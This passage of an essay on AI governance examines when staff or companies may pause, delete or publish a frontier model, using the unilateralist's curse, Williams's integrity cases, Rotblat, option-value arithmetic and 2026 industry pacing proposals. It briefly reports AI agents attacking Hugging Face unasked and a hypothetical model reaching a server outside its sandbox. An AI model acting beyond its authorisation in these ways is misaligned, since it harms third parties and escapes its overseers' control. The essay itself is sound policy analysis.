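Bostrom and colleagues raise this case against their own view and offer several answers. People may remember the lone actors who turned out to be right and forget the others. The imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the documents published. And even if lone action has done more good than harm in the past, this may be because people were far too obedient and the curse happened to push them in the right direction. Adding outsiders to the vote is a little too convenient, since anyone can get the answer they want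 by choosing who votes. The point about obedience is better, but it also means that conforming is bad advice wherever people are still too obedient.

They may well be too obedient in most places. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on a web forum, lists people who did great good by acting alone, among them Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. The essay argues that dissenters already face plenty of pressure, from loyalty to friends to lost promotions and prison, and that a general principle of conformity would add to it. A reader's comment below the essay adds that the curse assumes everyone wants the common good, but many of the people who kept Ellsberg's documents secret had taken part in what the documents revealed.

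The same doubt applies to an AI company whose staff own shares in it. If colleagues outvoted the head of safety, she could reasonably ask how much each of them would lose from a pause.

This objection is strongest for warnings. A warning gives other people evidence and leaves the decision with them, so a mistaken one usually does limited damage unless the information itself is dangerous. The objection is weaker for rescues that destroy something, because the rescuer's mistake cannot be undone.

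### Authority from the people affected

According to the argument from legitimacy, a person making a decision that binds everyone needs authority from the people who will have to live with the result, however good her judgement is. Similarly, a spectator at a football match can't award a penalty, even if he had a better view of the foul than the referee.

In the late 1970s, staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it. As Bostrom and colleagues tell the story, the staff objected that a small security elite was making nuclear policy without public scrutiny. This was a reasonable complaint about legitimacy. But it also applied to the magazine, whether or not publication did any harm, because a handful of journalists had decided for everyone, and permanently, that the mechanism should be public.

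It is less clear who ought to have a say. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three people who could each carry out some project. Two of them favour it, but almost all the millions of people it would affect think it harmful. A vote among the three would approve the project, but it seems morally better to ask the millions. Letting only capable people vote can also skew the result, because some people lack the capability because they thought the project was a bad idea and never prepared for it. A vote among the companies able to build frontier systems would have this defect, since it would leave out everyone who had decided that such systems were too dangerous to build.

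Bostrom and colleagues leave the question open. Nobody can poll the world at short notice, and future generations can't vote at all. A workable version of the argument therefore needs a weaker requirement, perhaps only that whoever decides must hold an office that the people affected can control through their governments, and must explain the decision to them.

Consequentialists usually value authority because it leads to better decisions and fewer fights. On their view, it has no value when the people in charge are about to let everybody die, and those who died would have had no say in that decision either. This reply is hard to dismiss. Most people would forgive a sailor who grabbed the wheel because the captain was asleep and the ship was heading for rocks. But that sailor can then wake the captain and hand the wheel back. It would be much harder to forgive him for sinking the ship in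 harbour because he expected the captain to fall asleep at sea.

Letting the run continue isn't automatically more legitimate than stopping it. The chief executive has authority over his company's computers, but if the run is dangerous, he is imposing a risk on millions of people who never agreed to it. He needs their authority to continue at least as much as the head of safety needs it to stop him.

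### George and Jim

Bernard Williams, who wrote about practical necessity, also wrote the best-known defence of the idea that a person's own acts have a special place in her decisions. In *Against Utilitarianism*, he describes two men under pressure from what others will do.

George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children, and he can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George opposes chemical weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man who will push the research harder.

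Jim is visiting a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers as a warning to protesters. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots the other one himself. If Jim refuses, all twenty will die. The villagers beg him to accept.

A utilitarian will normally say that George should take the job and Jim should shoot, and that both answers are obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) explains that Williams supposed the utilitarian was right about Jim and did not think the answers were wrong, though readers often assume he did. His argument did not rely on any kind of act being forbidden whatever the consequences.

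Williams objected to the way utilitarians reach their answers. They count a death that Jim causes and a death that he fails to prevent as equally bad, even though someone else does the killing in the second case. Williams thought this difference mattered a great deal. If Jim refuses, the villagers die because the captain has decided to kill them. Jim may be open to criticism for letting it happen, but the killing is part of the captain's plans, not his.

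Williams called this a question of integrity, by which he meant wholeness rather than honesty. People act from commitments they have built their lives around. If a theory requires them to drop these commitments whenever someone else's plans change which action would do the most good, it treats them as instruments for producing good results. Williams thought no recognisable person could live like that.

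The older chemist's argument is common in AI, where people justify joining or staying in the race by saying that somebody less careful would take their place. Williams shows that a rival's eagerness can't settle on its own whether George should take the job, because George also has to decide whether making chemical weapons is something he can do. Williams doesn't show that George must turn the job down.

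The usual reply is that this is self-indulgent. Nineteen people would die so that Jim could avoid having killed anyone, and any sensible morality asks people to put their own commitments aside in an emergency. Williams denied that Jim's reluctance is just distress to be weighed against the deaths, though he agreed that if it were, nineteen lives would outweigh it. But by conceding that Jim should probably shoot, he also accepted that integrity can give way when lives are at stake.

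But Jim's case is unusually clear. He knows what will happen if he refuses, and the people whose lives are at stake are asking him to act. The head of safety doesn't know what her model will do, and nobody at risk from it has asked her to act. Jim can also treat the shooting as somebody else's project, but she can't treat the run that way, because it is her company's model and her job is to make it safe. Integrity therefore gives her no excuse for letting the run continue, though it does count against a drastic act whose only justification is what a competitor might do next spring.

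### Deleting, publishing or pausing

Suppose ten people at the company can delete the weights, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a sound model is too dangerous to keep. If all ten feel free to act on their own judgement, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them deletes it. If they can only pause the run, there is still a 65% chance of a mistaken stop, but they can discuss it and restart the run.

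The curse does no harm when stopping is the right thing to do. Suppose the run really is dangerous, and each of the ten has only a 30% chance of recognising this. If only one of them can pause it, there is a 70% chance that the run continues. If any of the ten can, that chance falls to about 3%. So by the same formula, it is reckless to let any of ten people delete the model but fairly sensible to let any of them pause it, provided that mistaken pauses do little harm.

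Letting any one person stop a run can have drawbacks. Bostrom and colleagues describe a reverse form of the unilateralist's curse, in which any member of a group can block something, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto, so the most pessimistic member decides for everyone. A run that any of ten nervous people could halt every night might never finish. The head of safety could also keep stopping the run while the chief executive keeps restarting it.

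Open release is more exposed to the curse than deletion is, because the people who could release a dangerous model don't all work for the same company. If ten companies have models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and one of them decides the danger is exaggerated and publishes its weights, the other nine achieve very little by withholding theirs.

A pause is like the chemist's malaria drug in that other people will check the decision later. The head of safety therefore needs less certainty to pause than to take a step nobody can review. Her claim to authority is also easier to defend, because a pause leaves the board, and perhaps a government, with a decision to make. Deleting the weights would take that decision away from them, and publishing the weights would impose the result on people all over the world.

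The difference between pausing and deleting is less sharp when it comes to integrity, since either would be her own act. But if she is wrong, she would be responsible for less harm after a pause than after a deletion, which would destroy the work of hundreds of colleagues because of her own guess.

A consequentialist also has to count the precedent that the head of safety would set by destroying a frontier system without permission. Williams thought that neither George's choice nor Jim's would set an example, because George's was too private and Jim's too strange. Hers would be neither so private nor so strange, and other companies would probably hear about it and restrict their own safety staff's access, including the access needed to pause a run.

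None of this rules out deletion completely. If an intruder were halfway through copying the weights and nobody could cut the connection, pausing training would not help, and deleting the weights might be the only way to keep the intruder from getting a full copy.

### Refusing and resigning

Suppose the head of safety pauses the run and the chief executive orders the engineer to restart it. The engineer can refuse, as can anyone ordered to delete or publish the weights. Refusing seems safer than acting alone because it leaves things as they were, but how safe it is depends on the order. Refusing to delete the weights keeps the choice open, and superiors can still find someone else to delete them, but refusing to pause a dangerous run lets the danger continue.

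Refusing an order often makes a difference, though George's colleague would call it pointless if someone else will carry out the order. After a refusal, the company must persuade a second person. If each of two people has an independent 10% chance of wrongly agreeing to a deletion, the chance that both do is 1%.

Resigning goes further, because the person gives up whatever influence the job provided. The classic case is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who at the end of 1944 left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the atomic bomb. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it became clear that Germany would not succeed in building a bomb.

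Rotblat realised in early 1939 that splitting uranium might produce an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says he thought scientists should not work on weapons but feared that German scientists would have fewer scruples. He eventually reasoned that if Britain had a bomb too, Hitler would not dare to use his. That August he asked his old professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein, what to do. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, Wertenstein said he would not do such work himself but left the decision to Rotblat's conscience. Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland, and Rotblat, by then in Liverpool, proposed work on a bomb.

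Bostrom and colleagues suggest that this may have been a case of the unilateralist's curse. Other physicists had probably noticed the same possibility and kept quiet, and the one who spoke up started the British project. That account may overstate his importance, since Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were soon working on the idea independently in Birmingham. But the fear of a German bomb that had persuaded him to overcome his scruples turned out to be greatly exaggerated.

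He began to suspect this soon after he reached Los Alamos in early 1944 and saw how much effort a bomb required. That March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. In October the head of the British team, James Chadwick, told Rotblat of intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave. Security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to give the secret to the Soviets. He showed that the accusation was false, and they let him go on condition that he told nobody why. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland.

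Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, but they stayed. In *Rotblat Account*, he says the reason he heard most often was curiosity. They wanted to see whether the bomb would work before joining the debate about using it. Others hoped it would end the war with Japan quickly, or feared for their careers. The majority had no moral qualms. The test was in July 1945 and the first bomb fell on Hiroshima three weeks later, so those who had waited for the test had very little time to argue.

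It is hard to say that Rotblat should have stayed, since he was measuring radiation and had no power over how anyone used the bomb. But his departure didn't slow the project, and because he had to keep his reason secret, it gave his colleagues no cause to reconsider. He first explained it publicly some forty years later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985). Although leaving saved nobody in Japan, it ended his own part in a project whose purpose he no longer shared, and that matters on Williams's view.

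Rotblat did not think that leaving had ended his responsibility, which he felt especially strongly because he had started work on the bomb in Britain. He moved into medical physics, campaigned against nuclear weapons and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, with which he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Even so, he admitted that he could not guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation.

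The head of safety has more power than Rotblat had, so her resignation could do more harm. If she resigned on Friday night without pausing the run, the engineer would still be waiting for an order that only the chief executive could then give. She would in effect have chosen to let the run continue. If she paused it first and resigned only after the chief executive restarted it, she would at least have used her power.

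A consequentialist would still ask who will replace her, and her replacement may well be someone who objects less. That is a reason to stay while she can still influence what happens, but not whatever happens, because fear of a worse successor would then keep every conscientious person in a bad job indefinitely. If she does leave, she should tell the board why, so that her successor can't claim that nobody knew about Friday.

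## Whether the decision can be put off: the value of waiting and the pressure of rivals

A pause is useful mainly because people may know more when it ends. Its value depends on what they can learn in the meantime, what they lose by waiting, and what competitors do. There is little point in holding back a dangerous model if another company is about to release one just like it. AI companies have used this argument to explain why they can't slow down alone, and during 2026 several of their leaders began asking for ways to slow down together.

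### Option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered when to develop a piece of wilderness. Suppose a government could dam a valley. Once it floods the valley, it can't get the wilderness back. If it waits ten years, it can still build the dam, and by then it may know much better how much people value the valley.

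In a simple analysis, a government averages the costs and benefits as they look today and builds the dam if the total is positive. Arrow and Fisher showed that governments that reason this way will build too often, because they treat both choices as final, when a government that waits can look at new information and choose again. Their argument doesn't assume that the government dislikes risk. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

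Let V be the value of doing something irreversible, and let the value of not doing it be zero. Someone who must decide today can expect at best the average of V, or zero if that average is negative. Someone who learns V first will go ahead only when V is positive. If E stands for the average over all the possibilities, she can expect E[max(V, 0)], which is never lower:

E[max(V, 0)] ≥ max(E[V], 0)

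The difference between the two sides is the most that waiting can be worth.

The argument for waiting can fail for two reasons. The information may come only from going ahead, as when a company can't find out how customers will use a product until they have it. Waiting may also do permanent harm, for example if the river floods every spring and drowns people whom the dam would have saved.

### Testing before publishing

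Suppose a company has finished a model and is deciding whether to publish the weights. All the numbers here are invented, and they count gains and losses to everyone, not just to the company. The model is safe with probability 0.9, in which case publishing it brings a gain of 100. With probability 0.1 it is dangerous, and publishing it causes a loss of 800. Releasing it now is therefore worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 800 = 10

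This is more than zero, so a simple comparison of averages favours release.

The company could run a test first. The test catches a share s of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm, and the delay costs d. If the test finds a danger, the company keeps the weights private and gets nothing. Otherwise it publishes. The expected gain is still 90, but the expected loss falls from 80 to 80(1 − s), so waiting is worth

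90 − 80(1 − s) − d = 10 + 80s − d

This is better than immediate release whenever d is below 80s. A test that catches half of all dangerous models would justify losing up to 40 to delay, which is four times the value of immediate release.

Waiting is valuable here mostly because nobody can recall published weights. If the company kept the model on its own computers and could withdraw it after a tenth of the harm, the loss would be 80 instead of 800, and the test would justify a delay costing at most 8s, where s is the share of dangerous models it catches. False alarms also reduce the delay that a test can justify. If the test wrongly flagged one safe model in ten, the company would lose 9 of its expected gain, and a test that catches half of dangerous models would justify a delay costing at most 31 instead of 40.

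If s is zero, the company loses d and learns nothing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes roughly this point about early calls for a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks they made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them for those dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are capable enough to teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He may underrate what people could have done in 2023 to prepare laws and institutions, which didn't require a capable model, but he is right that a pause needs a plan for learning something.

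### When a rival may do it anyway

Now suppose that a rival has a similar model with the same flaw, if there is one. If the company's model is dangerous and the company holds it back, the rival causes the same loss anyway with probability r. Catching the flaw then prevents the loss only with probability 1 − r, so waiting is better when

d < 80s(1 − r)

If s and r are both 0.5, the limit is 20. If r is 1, the limit is zero and waiting is never worthwhile, however good the test is.

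The formula makes several assumptions:

- The gain survives the delay, so a safe model is still worth 100 when the company publishes it later.
- If both companies publish dangerous models, the loss happens only once.
- The rival doesn't change its plans because of what the company does.
- The company cares about harm to other people as much as harm to itself.

These assumptions are generous in places, but the formula still helps us judge the claim that competition leaves a company no choice. The claim is true if r is 1, and it can be true for a lower r if the cost of delay is high. If the delay costs 10 and the test catches half of dangerous models, r has to be above 0.75. With those figures, a company that says it had to release should be able to explain why its rival was more than 75% likely to cause the same harm. It isn't enough that the rival was working hard or was only a few months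 behind.

The company can also lower r by warning the rival if its test finds a flaw, since the rival probably doesn't want a catastrophe either. If a warning cut r from 0.5 to 0.25, the limit would rise from 20 to 30. A company that treats its rivals' behaviour as fixed overlooks this advantage of testing.

The assumption about the gain is the weakest. If the company loses a share g of the gain by publishing late, waiting loses it an extra 90g. With s and r at 0.5 and no other loss from delay, the company should still wait unless it expects to lose more than about 22% of the gain. It could easily lose more than that if a rival took its customers. This may not be a loss to the world, since the customers would still have a model. Executives who say they can't wait are often thinking of their own share of the benefits, and they may also leave out most of the harm, which would fall on other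 people. If a company counted only a tenth of the possible loss, it would wait only a tenth as long.

It also matters what the rival believes. Suppose two companies are in the same position, each can run a test that catches half of dangerous models, and they share the results. The delay costs 15. Each company's choice is then worth the following to it:

| | The rival tests first | The rival releases now |
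|---|---|---|
| The company tests first | 35 | −5 |
| The company releases now | 10 | 10 |

If each expects the other to test, both will test and get 35, but if each expects the other to rush, both will rush and get 10. Neither is greedy or reckless in the second case, and each can truthfully say that the other's haste made waiting pointless. Each needs only a reliable way to know that the other will wait.

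Things are worse if a company that releases alone also takes business worth 30 from the one that waits. Releasing alone is then worth 40, more than the 35 from testing together, and waiting alone is worth −35. Each company now does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Somebody has to enforce the rule, because even a company that trusted its rival to wait would do better by rushing.

In *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) call this kind of problem a social dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all behaved in a certain way, but each stands to lose enough by doing so that they are deterred. They focus mainly on employees who could lose their jobs by objecting to unethical work, but they see the same problem among companies, because a firm that takes on the burden of careful development alone may fall behind. They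 also acknowledge that careful development is sometimes good for business. Much of the disagreement about pledges to pause is over whether careful development would put companies at a disadvantage or benefit them.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that event.

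Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. According to GovAI, the main reason for the change was that the risk of catastrophe depends on what every frontier developer does, so a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* quotes the policy's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *Time* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* adds that the company also blamed the lack of regulation.

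Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, and under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. This is partly reasonable, because r is low, at least for a while, for a company with a long lead and may be high for one with no lead. But under the formula, waiting can still be worthwhile after the lead disappears. With s and r both at 0.5, the company has no guarantee that its restraint will prevent anything, yet a delay is still worthwhile if the resulting loss is no more than 20.

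The policy's claim about a less safe world goes further than this. Even if r were 1, a pause would only be useless. To make the world less safe, it must also remove something that makes the world safer. Presumably, a careful company that falls behind loses some influence over how others behave, and its safety researchers no longer work on the most capable models. That could happen, but any company with a high opinion of itself would believe it.

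Critics mostly objected that Anthropic would now be judging itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complained that the company was giving up hard commitments and would rely instead on arguments it found reasonable. Outsiders could already ask under the old policy whether the required safeguards were in place, but now they also have to ask whether the company has estimated its rivals' progress honestly, when it makes more money if it estimates that they are close.

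People also disagreed about whether Anthropic had ever promised to pause regardless of its rivals. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the web forum LessWrong, one participant quoted an earlier account of such policies, in which developers would delay "if needed" to get safeguards ready in time. The participant thought it would be strange to read this as having an unstated exception for when other companies weren't delaying. But the same account also mentioned escape clauses and warned that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone. Because the promise can be read both ways, it is of little use to a rival deciding whether to wait.

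Mowshowitz credits the original policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and with inspiring parts of the safety laws in California and New York. This suggests that rivals will copy a company that goes first when they give up little by doing so. But they would give up much more by stopping a training run than by writing a framework, so this is weak evidence that they would have copied a pause.

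### Calls to slow down together

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", where automated AI development means using AI to build better AI. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers, in one country or worldwide, may build systems above a given capability level.

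The letter asked for the ability to slow down later, which would itself be an option, like the Off Switch that Barnett and Scher want governments to build. Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous enough to slow down now can still want governments to be able to do it if the evidence changes. But an option loses its value if people let it expire. In an essay the month before, Amodei wrote that measures to preserve options, such as transparency laws, had felt like all that was possible but were no longer enough.

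By September Amodei was calling for the companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

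His plan has three steps. Each company would first give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that others could check whether it was keeping its promises. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

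The order of the steps makes sense. If each company would wait if its rivals did, evaluators could assure it that the others were waiting. If each would rather rush while the others waited, evaluators could only report the cheating, and the second step would be needed to stop it.

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation, including what he called speed limits. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* describes one of them, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next ones. Anthropic had started a voluntary wait of 14 days. The difference roughly measures how much longer one company thinks it could wait if its rivals had to wait too.

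OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and OpenAI. It argues that keeping people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans. The post treats competition as good for progress and consumer choice, and says it helps prevent power from concentrating. It also says that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. OpenAI therefore wants companies to keep competing, but under shared limits.

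OpenAI proposed that the industry set limits on how far AI may surpass people, which it could raise as safeguards improved. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards.

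OpenAI suggests using perplexity, together with other evaluations, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It can help people tell whether a model has become more capable, but not whether it is dangerous. In the example, it therefore helps with deciding when to run the test but doesn't raise s. Requiring better monitoring might raise s by giving people a better chance of noticing a dangerous model.

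Rivals would also have to be able to check a shared threshold. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes, citing TechCrunch, that OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. The company evidently knows that this is a problem, since its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had already called for common measurements in September.

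The larger gap, which InfoCom also points out, is that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. That may be fine if every company would really prefer to wait as long as the others did, but the proposal would fail if even one large company wanted to get ahead while the rest were careful.

### Benefits, China and other objections

Slowing AI development can also harm people. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a year's delay could lead to a great many deaths, which would be as irreversible as any harm from a dangerous model. Barnett and Scher, who want a worldwide halt, also list slower benefits among its drawbacks. Delay in the example could therefore mean lost lives as well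 as lost revenue, so waiting isn't necessarily the cautious choice.

But the benefits would have to be very large to outweigh a short wait for a good test. In the example, a delay does more harm than good only if the loss from it exceeds 80s(1 − r), and a pause of two or three months would postpone a cure by about two or three months. A halt lasting decades is much harder to defend in this way, unless its supporters are right that the chance of extinction is high. The loss also depends on what the company stops, because doctors and scientists can go on using existing models while it tests the next one.

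The other main objection is that an American slowdown would let China take the lead. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that President Trump has used this argument in favour of lighter rules. Amodei shares the worry and still thinks that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposes slowing China too, by blocking its purchases of chips and chipmaking equipment and cutting off its remote access to data centres.

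How long the United States can wait depends on its lead over China. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate, from his second essay, that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A wait of 60 to 90 days could therefore use up most of one company's lead over its American rivals, which is a good reason to make all of them wait. It would also use up between a sixth and a half of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. The United States could wait this long once and keep its lead, but perhaps not for every new model, unless China slowed down too.

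If American AI progress slowed, China's might slow somewhat too, even without an agreement. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies learn from American ones by training on the outputs of American models and possibly by stealing algorithms and weights. Slower American progress would leave them less to copy. This is plausible while China is behind, but less so if it is about to overtake. A long slowdown would probably need an agreement that each side could verify. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Amodei thinks the stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely, but they also point out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites.

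It would help if people said which objection to a pause they were relying on. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. Someone who answers yes is worried about rivals and should be working hard for an agreement. Someone who answers no thinks the benefits are worth the risk even without a race, and shouldn't blame the race for the decision to continue. Amodei gives reasons of both kinds, since he also thinks AI has great benefits and people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, though Mowshowitz reasonably wonders how the company would find out.

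Another critic, a startup founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could block it, and that the established companies would end up writing the rules. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, by contrast, thinks slowing down is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. The founder's objection is a reason to be careful about who runs the checks. Casar's objection would be decisive if no test could tell a safe superintelligence from a dangerous one, since s would then be zero and waiting for better information would be pointless.

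### A duty to avoid dilemmas

In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), the American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that people have a duty to arrange their affairs so that they don't face moral dilemmas. She was replying to philosophers who thought that a set of moral rules must contradict itself if it ever required someone to do two incompatible things.

Marcus imagined a simple card game in which two players each turn over a card. A black card beats a red one, and a high card beats a low one. These rules conflict when a red ace meets a black two, because each card beats the other. But with a lucky shuffle, the players could get through the whole deck without this happening. Marcus called rules consistent if there are possible circumstances in which people could obey all of them, so the rules of this game are consistent, and any conflict comes from the order of the cards.

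Marcus thought that moral dilemmas are real, and that a person caught in one can't escape guilt by showing that she had to choose. But since circumstances create the conflict, people can often prevent it by changing the circumstances. Someone who is about to make two promises should check that she can keep both. Marcus extended this to institutions, which she thought people should design so that such conflicts arise as rarely as possible.

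This doesn't help someone who is already in a dilemma, and nobody can foresee every dilemma. But it matters when a company claims that competition has left it no choice. Even if that is true today, others can ask what the company did last year to bring about an agreement, or to make its safety tests quicker and cheaper. If the company lobbied against every common rule, the lack of such rules would be a poor excuse for racing.

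A person can also avoid a dilemma by dropping one of the two obligations. Anthropic had promised to pause but feared what would happen if it paused alone, and it resolved this conflict by removing the promise. This fits Marcus's principle only superficially, because the danger that prompted the promise remains. If the company also has a duty not to build a system that it can't make safe, that duty still conflicts with its fear of pausing alone. Amodei has since pressed for laws that would make the company's rivals pause too, which is much closer to what Marcus had in mind.

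Strümke and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for employees. A doctor who refuses to do something unethical can point to a professional code, and the hospital will have trouble finding another doctor to do it. They think AI developers need a code of this kind, so that nobody has to choose between a job and doing the right thing. They even argue that a code would free companies from the pressure to do unethical work, because they couldn't find anyone to do it. A code would at least make employees feel less alone when they refuse, but the argument about companies seems too optimistic. Doctors need a licence and can lose it, while a company can hire programmers from anywhere in the world and increasingly use AI instead.

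### Tying oneself to the mast

Precommitment means restricting one's own later choices, usually because one expects to choose badly under pressure. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. Semafor reports that when Anthropic changed its policy, one of its board members said they preferred more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

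Option value is a serious argument for flexibility, because a commitment limits how people can respond to new information. A rule written in 2023 may require a safeguard that turns out to be useless, or set a threshold in the wrong place. But flexibility is valuable only if the people who have it use new information well. A company that is losing customers to a rival, with investors waiting for its next model, may come to think its safeguards are good enough because it needs them to be.

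A commitment can also change what rivals do. In the example of the two companies, each would test first if it were sure that the other would. If one binds itself to test, and the other can see that it has, the other will do better by testing too. The first company gains 25 by giving up a choice, because both now get 35 instead of 10. But if a rival can win business by rushing, it can take advantage of the company that made the promise. Anthropic's pledge could therefore have started a coordinated slowdown or made Anthropic lose ground, depending on how its rivals responded. Their response was never tested, because Anthropic never paused under the pledge.

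A conditional promise avoids some of this risk. A company could promise to wait if its main rivals made the same promise and let evaluators check that they were keeping it. The company would lose little if its rivals refused, and it would show that it was telling the truth when it said only competition kept it from waiting. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders recommends looking for rules that would be good for anyone in a similar situation to follow, and that limit the damage if the person following them is wrong. A company that thinks it must race because it is the most responsible one should consider what happens if all its rivals think the same about themselves.

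A precommitment is weak if the company that made it can rewrite it, just as the ropes would have been little use if Odysseus could have untied them himself. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare AI rules to those of stock exchanges, which automatically stop trading when a crash reaches a level the exchange fixed beforehand. They also ask whether a company's power to stop would hold if its competitors carried on, which is when a voluntary promise is most likely to fail. An outside agency could hold the company to its promise and still correct mistakes. Amodei's waiting period, for example, would exempt safety work, and a qualified agency could extend it.

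Precommitting to a pause is also much safer than precommitting to a deletion, because people can correct a mistaken pause. The commitment should be firm about stopping but leave open what happens next, since the purpose of stopping is to learn more.

If the company in the invented case had done this before it started training, the head of safety would have faced an easier decision on Friday night. A written rule could have required the run to pause after any access to a server outside the sandbox until the board's safety committee had seen a report, whatever the nearest competitor was doing. The engineer could then have stopped the run without waiting for an order, and the chief executive would have had to persuade the committee to restart it. He might still have had a good argument about the competitor, but the committee would have heard it on Monday, after reading the report.

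## How people decide when every option is bad

If the company has no such rule, the head of safety must decide for herself on Friday night, with little time and few facts. In the model behind the unilateralist's curse, people's errors are random, but psychologists who study emergencies and failing projects have found that errors mostly go in the same direction. People who have only bad options tend to wait, so she seems more likely to miss a stop she should have made than to delete the system in a panic. But much of the evidence comes from simulations and questionnaires, and some well-known results did not hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments.

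### Decision inertia

Emergency commanders often have to choose between options that could each get somebody killed. *Decision inertia* (Alison, Power and colleagues, 2015) reports that even experienced commanders often take no action when the choice is hard. They keep thinking about the problem, with little or no chance of learning anything new, and never commit to an option. This is different from ignoring the problem or choosing to postpone the decision. *Decision Inertia in Critical Incidents* (Power and Alison, 2019) describes people repeatedly assessing the situation, thinking up options and comparing them until they have lost the chance to act.

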